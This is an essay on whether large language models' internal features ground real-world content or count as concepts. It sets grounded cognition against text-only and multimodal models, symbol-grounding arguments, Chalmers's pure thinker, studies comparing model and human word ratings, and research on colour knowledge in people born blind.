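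In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) says, as most structuralists now do, that a match in structure gives a state content only if the system uses the match and this use explains how the system succeeds at some task. The closer the match, the better the system should do at that task.

The standard example is a rat's *place cells*, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected to each other, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain can run through these connections while the rat stays still and find a short path to a goal. If the connections didn't match the layout, the path would be wrong, so the match explains the rat's success in reaching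 the goal.

Williams says we have to rule out two other explanations before we can say this about a language model. The match might be a coincidence, or the model might be using some other structure that happens to resemble the one in the world. For example, a model could place lighthouses near harbours because this helps it predict which words appear together, without using the arrangement for anything to do with coasts.

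Researchers could test this by distorting the arrangement, for example by moving the lighthouse feature towards pizza and away from harbours, while leaving the model's ability to produce the word "lighthouse" intact. If the model then made mistakes about where lighthouses stand, in proportion to the distortion, the arrangement would have the role that Williams requires. If the mistakes were the same for questions about photographs and questions in text, the model would be using one arrangement for both.

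Even a structure that a model uses may not correspond to anything real. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* points out that pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents and monsters. The words "dragon", "serpent" and "monster" are related in much the same way, so a dragon feature could respond to both pictures and text even though there are no dragons to cause either. Such a feature is harder to explain with theories that tie content to causes in the world than with the shared-statistics reading, since people draw dragons and write about them in similar ways.

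### Concepts as an interface

Much of this argument assumes that a shared feature must be either a symbol or part of perception. A commentary that the psychologist Joshua Hartshorne co-wrote on *The Best Game in Town* accepts language-like representations but argues that we can't understand them apart from the rest of the mind.

In 2024 Shea proposed that a concept is an interface between people's general-purpose capacity for reasoning and their special-purpose systems for perception, movement, emotion and evaluation. Reasoning can combine almost any concepts, whatever their subject, as it would combine symbols. Each special-purpose system has its own information and its own way of processing it, and a concept can also draw on that information.

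Suppose you wonder whether a sofa will fit through a door. You can combine SOFA and DOOR in that question without picturing either. To answer it, you might imagine tilting the sofa, which uses your visual system. You can then return to general reasoning and consider the result along with the price to decide whether to buy the sofa. The concept SOFA has to work in both general reasoning and visual imagination, so classifying it as only a symbol or only a visual record leaves out part of what it does.

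This account fits some of the findings about networks better than either alternative. In the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, separate components extract information from pictures and text, but the components that then produce the answer are largely interchangeable between the two. A feature located where these stages meet could give later layers the same representation for both kinds of input. It would not have to be arbitrary, and it could leave out visual details as long as the model could still get them from the image positions when a question required them.

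But an interface has to work in both directions, and the common design for adding images to a language model allows only one. The vision encoder sends its output to the language model, which can't send anything back. If you ask such a model about the bridge's towers without showing it a picture, the bridge feature can't make the encoder produce one, whereas SOFA can make you imagine a sofa. The feature can only activate what the language model itself has stored.

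Models that produce images as well as text would allow a better test. Researchers could ask a question in text that is easier to answer with a picture, such as which of two bridges has the taller towers relative to its length. They could then check whether activity normally involved in producing images appears before the answer, and whether disrupting that activity makes the answer worse. If both happened, the feature would be connecting reasoning to a special-purpose system in the way Shea describes.

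## Whether text-only models count against grounded cognition

A person who wonders whether a sofa will fit through a door can imagine tilting the sofa. A language model that has learned only from text can't do this, because it has no visual system, but it may still give sensible advice. If it uses concepts to do so, then concepts don't require perception, and grounded cognition seems false.

### The argument and what it could refute

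The argument has two premises:

1. A text-only model has no senses.
2. A text-only model has concepts.

If both are true, a system can have concepts without senses, so perceptual grounding is not necessary for concepts.

Critics of language models also start from the premise that the models lack senses, but they reach the opposite conclusion. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) states their argument that language models lack genuine thought because genuine thought requires senses. If text-only models have no senses, then either they have no concepts or concepts don't require senses, and logic alone can't settle which.

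Even if the argument succeeds, it refutes only a strong form of grounded cognition. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes three positions on sensory simulation. Simulation might be strictly necessary for knowledge, it might be unnecessary but still contribute to it, or it might be neither necessary nor contribute. A machine that had concepts without senses would rule out only strict necessity. People could still use vision when they think about sofas, just as they use their legs to walk although a robot can move on wheels.

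Defenders of grounded cognition have two main replies to the objection from text-only models. They can say that the theory covers only human concepts, or they can deny that a text-only model's features are concepts.

### A theory of human concepts only

Grounded theorists restricted their theory to people before language models appeared. Chalmers notes that Barsalou had already allowed in 2016 that AI systems might have amodal concepts. Barsalou's entry on grounded cognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how brains store and replay states of perception, action and emotion, and it extends the account to other animals but not to machines. Much earlier, Thomas Aquinas thought that everything in the human intellect comes from the senses but that angels think without senses.

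In *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024) argue that language models superficially resemble people in what they do with language, but not in how they do it. But Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that it is too early to dismiss the models for lack of grounding, because whether they can tell us about human understanding depends on their internal representations and processes, which researchers are still working out.

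Restricting grounded cognition to human concepts doesn't protect one of its main arguments against amodal symbols, that symbols linked only to one another would be meaningless. That argument isn't specific to brains, so if a text-only model has meaningful concepts, it fails for people too. Grounded theorists would then have to rely on evidence from brain scans, reaction times and patients. They also can't consistently dismiss text-only models as irrelevant to human concepts while citing CLIP's visual-looking features as support.

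### Whether the features mean anything

The worry about meaningless symbols goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Each definition would lead only to more unknown characters. *Language writ large* applies this worry to ChatGPT, which it says completely lacks the sensorimotor grounding that lets people connect words to things. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues instead that a speaker's intentions have to fix what words mean, because the same words can express different things on different occasions, and that language models have no intentions.

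Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask Harnad's question about networks, which compute with vectors instead of symbols. They find that researchers use the word "grounding" for five different things:

| Kind of grounding | What the representation of a dog connects to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs themselves |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as an image of a dog |
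| Relational | Representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What another speaker means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs, for example in a database |

Only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because the other four kinds connect one representation to another. Harnad proposed sensorimotor grounding as the solution, but an image of a dog is also a representation, and something has to make it about dogs. Fodor made a similar point when he argued against mental pictures.

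According to the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), an internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and selection has given it the function of carrying that information. Text-only models can meet the first condition indirectly, because people who perceive the world wrote the text. People learn about quarks and ancient cities in much the same way. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to make chatbots more accurate and helpful. A state that survives this training because it helps the model give true answers has been selected for tracking the world. More tentatively, they suggest that training on text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. For example, networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game develop states that track the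 position on the board.

The argument from fine-tuning is weak where human judges decide which answers are accurate, because training then rewards what the judges believe. It would preserve a state that tracked common belief about a bridge as readily as one that tracked the bridge itself. This is another form of the disjunction problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, defends the more limited claim that language models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on language.

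If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, responding to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to be about the bridge. This would answer the charge of meaninglessness, but it wouldn't establish that the model has concepts, since they say explicitly that a state can have content in a system with no mind or understanding. They also raise the possibility that the content doesn't match human concepts at all. A grounded theorist can therefore still deny that the features are concepts, but needs a reason beyond their lack of perceptual grounding, because whether concepts need such grounding is the question in dispute.

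### Thinkers without senses

Chalmers tries to settle the matter without deciding whether language models think. He imagines a *pure thinker*, a being that can think but has never had senses or mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a man created floating in the air with his sight covered and his limbs apart, who feels nothing but would still affirm that he exists. The floating man has senses he isn't using, so Chalmers prefers an imaginary AI system that thinks only about arithmetic and proves there are infinitely many primes.

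A system that thinks without sensing is conceivable, and Chalmers holds that whatever is conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. The most serious reason would be a discovery that thinking is a process that requires sensing, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Chalmers sees no good candidate for such a discovery. The evidence suggests that some human concepts, such as RED, partly consist of sensory representations, but it doesn't suggest this of TWO.

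On Chalmers's view, a pure thinker could think about logic, causes and its own existence, but could not fully grasp redness or pain. If it could also send and receive text, it could think about Barack Obama, because a chain of causes would connect him to the name "Obama" in the text it receives. It would still understand "red" only in part, like Mary, the colour scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black and white room. Chalmers therefore concedes something to grounded cognition, and his position is close to Dove's view that some concepts are modal and others amodal.

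Chalmers finds it puzzling that accepting images might let a model escape these limits. An image file reaches a model as a sequence of numbers, and so would a text that spelled out the same image. A powerful model could process either, so it is hard to see why only one should give it sensory concepts. Chalmers considers three answers: neither kind of model can have sensory concepts, both can, or only models that accept images can, because images have a different role in them. He leans towards the second. He also expects that adding images would not improve a powerful model's performance on text tasks if they gave it no extra information, and notes that GPT-4 did about equally well on exams with and without images.

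A grounded theorist can reply that the arithmetic thinker shows at most that some abstract concepts don't need perception. For concepts like dog and bridge, the example has to be a thinker that learns from text, and people with senses wrote that text. Chalmers himself says that such models have an indirect kind of sensory grounding. The puzzle about multimodal models depends on their processing images and text in similar ways, but Nikankin and colleagues found almost no overlap between the components that processed the picture and those that processed the matching text. This supports the answer that images have a role of their own.

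### Where text-only models fall short of people

If perception contributes something that text can't, text-only models should do worst on the parts of a concept closest to the senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this on about 4,442 English words, using two large sets of human ratings. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses (including sensations inside the body) and through actions with each of five parts of the body.

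The researchers changed only one phrase in the instructions they gave to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. When they asked to what extent "you" experience something, the reply was that the model had no body, so they asked about "human beings" instead. The ratings therefore show how well a model can describe human experience.

For each model and each quality, the researchers compared the model's agreement with individual people to people's agreement with one another. This table counts the cases in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less:

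| Kind of quality | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Xu and colleagues also compared how similar words are to one another for models and for people. Pasta and roses both smell strong, for example, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance count too. OpenAI's models matched people best on non-sensorimotor qualities, less closely on sensory ones and least on motor ones. Google's models also matched people less closely on sensory and motor qualities than on non-sensorimotor ones, but the difference between sensory and motor was not significant.

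This decline fits grounded cognition, but the shared-statistics reading also predicts it. People seldom write about which muscles they use to open a jar, so text contains less information about movement than about whether something is pleasant. Xu and colleagues mention both explanations, but their data can't distinguish between them.

The researchers compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM to find out whether images help, because GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text. GPT-4 improved most on the qualities most closely related to vision in human ratings, including touch and ease of imagining. The strength of that relation explained about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, compared with 26 per cent for Gemini. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, and the researchers could not isolate the effect of any one difference. They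 also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed comparably to GPT-4, so a model can reach that level without images.

### Knowing about experience and drawing on it

Abstract concepts offer a different test, because grounded theorists say that people understand a word like "justice" partly through emotion, bodily feeling and social experience. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, by repeating two experiments in which people had listed properties, situations or associations that came to mind for an abstract word. In the larger one, with 293 nouns, the researchers sorted the answers into sensorimotor content, inner states and emotion, social content, and verbal associations. They then measured whether models and people gave each kind of answer for the same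 words.

No model came close to matching people. The best correlation was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In the other experiment, with different words and categories, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Models gave too many verbal associations and too few answers about emotions and inner states. They mentioned sensorimotor content about as often as people did, but for different words. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

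The same models did far better when the researchers named the dimension. When asked to rate how strongly 751 nouns relate to dimensions such as colour, emotion, morality and social life, the best model gave ratings that correlated with human ratings at about 0.76, against a ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models did better on this task.

The models might have worked out their ratings only because the question asked for them. To check, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to search two Gemma 3 models for relevant features. They took 426 nouns with a strong link to the senses, inner states, social life or abstract content, and had another model write ten sentences ending in each noun. They removed the noun and recorded which features were active when Gemma was about to supply it. They then gave Gemma prompts that asked for a word's properties, and compared how strongly each feature activated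 with the human ratings of the word.

For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with human ratings, and some features correlated with those ratings more strongly than Gemma's own ratings did. With 751 words, correlations this high would almost never arise by chance, but they could have a simpler explanation. In the human ratings that Xu and colleagues used, how concrete a word is has a correlation of 0.62 with how visual it is, so a feature that only separated concrete words from abstract ones might seem to track vision. Clamping the features at high values had modest effects in the expected direction. The sensory feature raised the share of sensorimotor answers by 5.3 per cent, and the social feature raised the share of social answers by 14.7 per cent. The strongest examples for some features also included words outside the intended category.

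The information is therefore present when Gemma is about to list properties, but it has little influence on the list. This may be because a rating question names the dimension to judge, whereas a request for properties leaves that choice open. People have written a great deal about what is emotional and what isn't, so the model only has to retrieve a fact about human life to give a rating. When asked for properties of grief, a person may remember a funeral or a feeling in the chest, but a model trained to predict text tends to produce the words that usually accompany "grief". Chlapanis and colleagues attribute the models' reliance on verbal associations to this training. Further training as a helpful assistant may also encourage answers that read like definitions.

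Barsalou would say that the models can describe an experience but can't re-enact it. That is a fair reading of the gap, but the gap isn't specific to text-only models, since Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 all accept images and also show it. Photographs may not help much when a model's answers leave out emotion and inner states.

### Colour without sight

People born blind offer a test of how much humans can learn about colour through language. A 2021 study by Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and others suggests that they understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why (National Eye Institute, 2021). This counts against John Locke's view that a blind person could learn that marigolds are called "yellow" without really understanding colour.

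Trott describes the study in more detail in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*. Sighted participants agreed with one another more than blind participants did about an object's usual colour. But both groups judged equally well how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour, giving high answers for strawberries and fire engines and lower ones for trousers. They also explained the colours in similar ways, such as by growth for plants and people's preferences for clothes. Some blind participants thought polar bears were black, and explained that black fur would absorb heat in the cold. They were wrong about the colour, but their reasoning was sensible and went beyond remembering which words occur together.

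Blind and sighted people differ in other ways. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes earlier work in which both groups agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. These participants were a little like the models that could rate a dimension but made little use of it unprompted. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

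Brain imaging suggests that people can learn about colour by two routes, sight and language. The neuroscientist Alfonso Caramazza told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that in people born blind, the word "red" produces activity in the same areas as "justice". These areas are in the anterior temporal lobe, the supposed hub for general knowledge. According to BPS Research Digest's *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (2019), one part of this lobe handles concepts with perceptible features and another handles concepts that people learn through language, which for blind people include colour.

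Sighted people seem to use both routes. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* found that some regions support knowledge of colour only in sighted people, while a region in the left anterior temporal lobe supports it in blind people too. The language route is therefore more than a substitute that develops when sight is missing. The routes also interact, since *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* concludes that even knowledge held in visual areas depends on a connection with the language system.

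These findings count against the claim that a concept like RED must consist of visual simulation, but vision could still normally contribute to it, because sighted people have a form of colour knowledge that blind people lack. *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* (2024) puts more weight on the similarities between blind and sighted people, and concludes that sensory experience has only a modest effect on concepts.

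However, the success of blind people shows only that a person can do without one sense, while a text-only model would have to do without all of them. Blind people can still feel the weight of a banana, hear traffic stop at a red light and notice that black clothes get hot in the sun.

### Text as a modality

The argument against grounded cognition also assumes that a text-only model has no senses, which is not obvious. Chalmers identifies three things that people associate with a sense: input from the outside world, rich sensory experience, and representations that resemble what they represent, as pictures do. Text gives a model the first, but perhaps not the other two. If input is enough, the model has a sense and the argument's first premise is false.

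If a modality is any kind of input with its own encoding, a text-only model has one modality, text. By the test of input specificity, everything in the model, even a feature for justice, then counts as modal because it responds to only one kind of input. Barsalou's own test is whether a network uses the same units for perception and thought. It gives a similar result, because a text-only model processes its input and computes its output in one stream of activity.

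But text is a strange thing to ground concepts in. When a person re-creates the experience of seeing a dog, the result has something in common with a dog's shape, whereas a model that re-creates the activity produced by the word "dog" is re-creating its response to an arbitrary sign. The same state could therefore be modal in relation to the model's input and arbitrary in relation to dogs. In people, these two descriptions apply to different states, because seeing a dog differs from reading the word. A text-only model can only read the word, so it is unclear what it would mean to call its concepts modal or amodal. Text also carries some of the structure of perception, such as the similarities between colours, so a model that reads only text is still influenced by the senses.

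The question makes more sense for systems that perceive and act. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, and the robot's body position and movements. In such a model, researchers could test whether the word "lift" activates the states that move the arm, and whether the model is worse at answering questions about lifting without those states.
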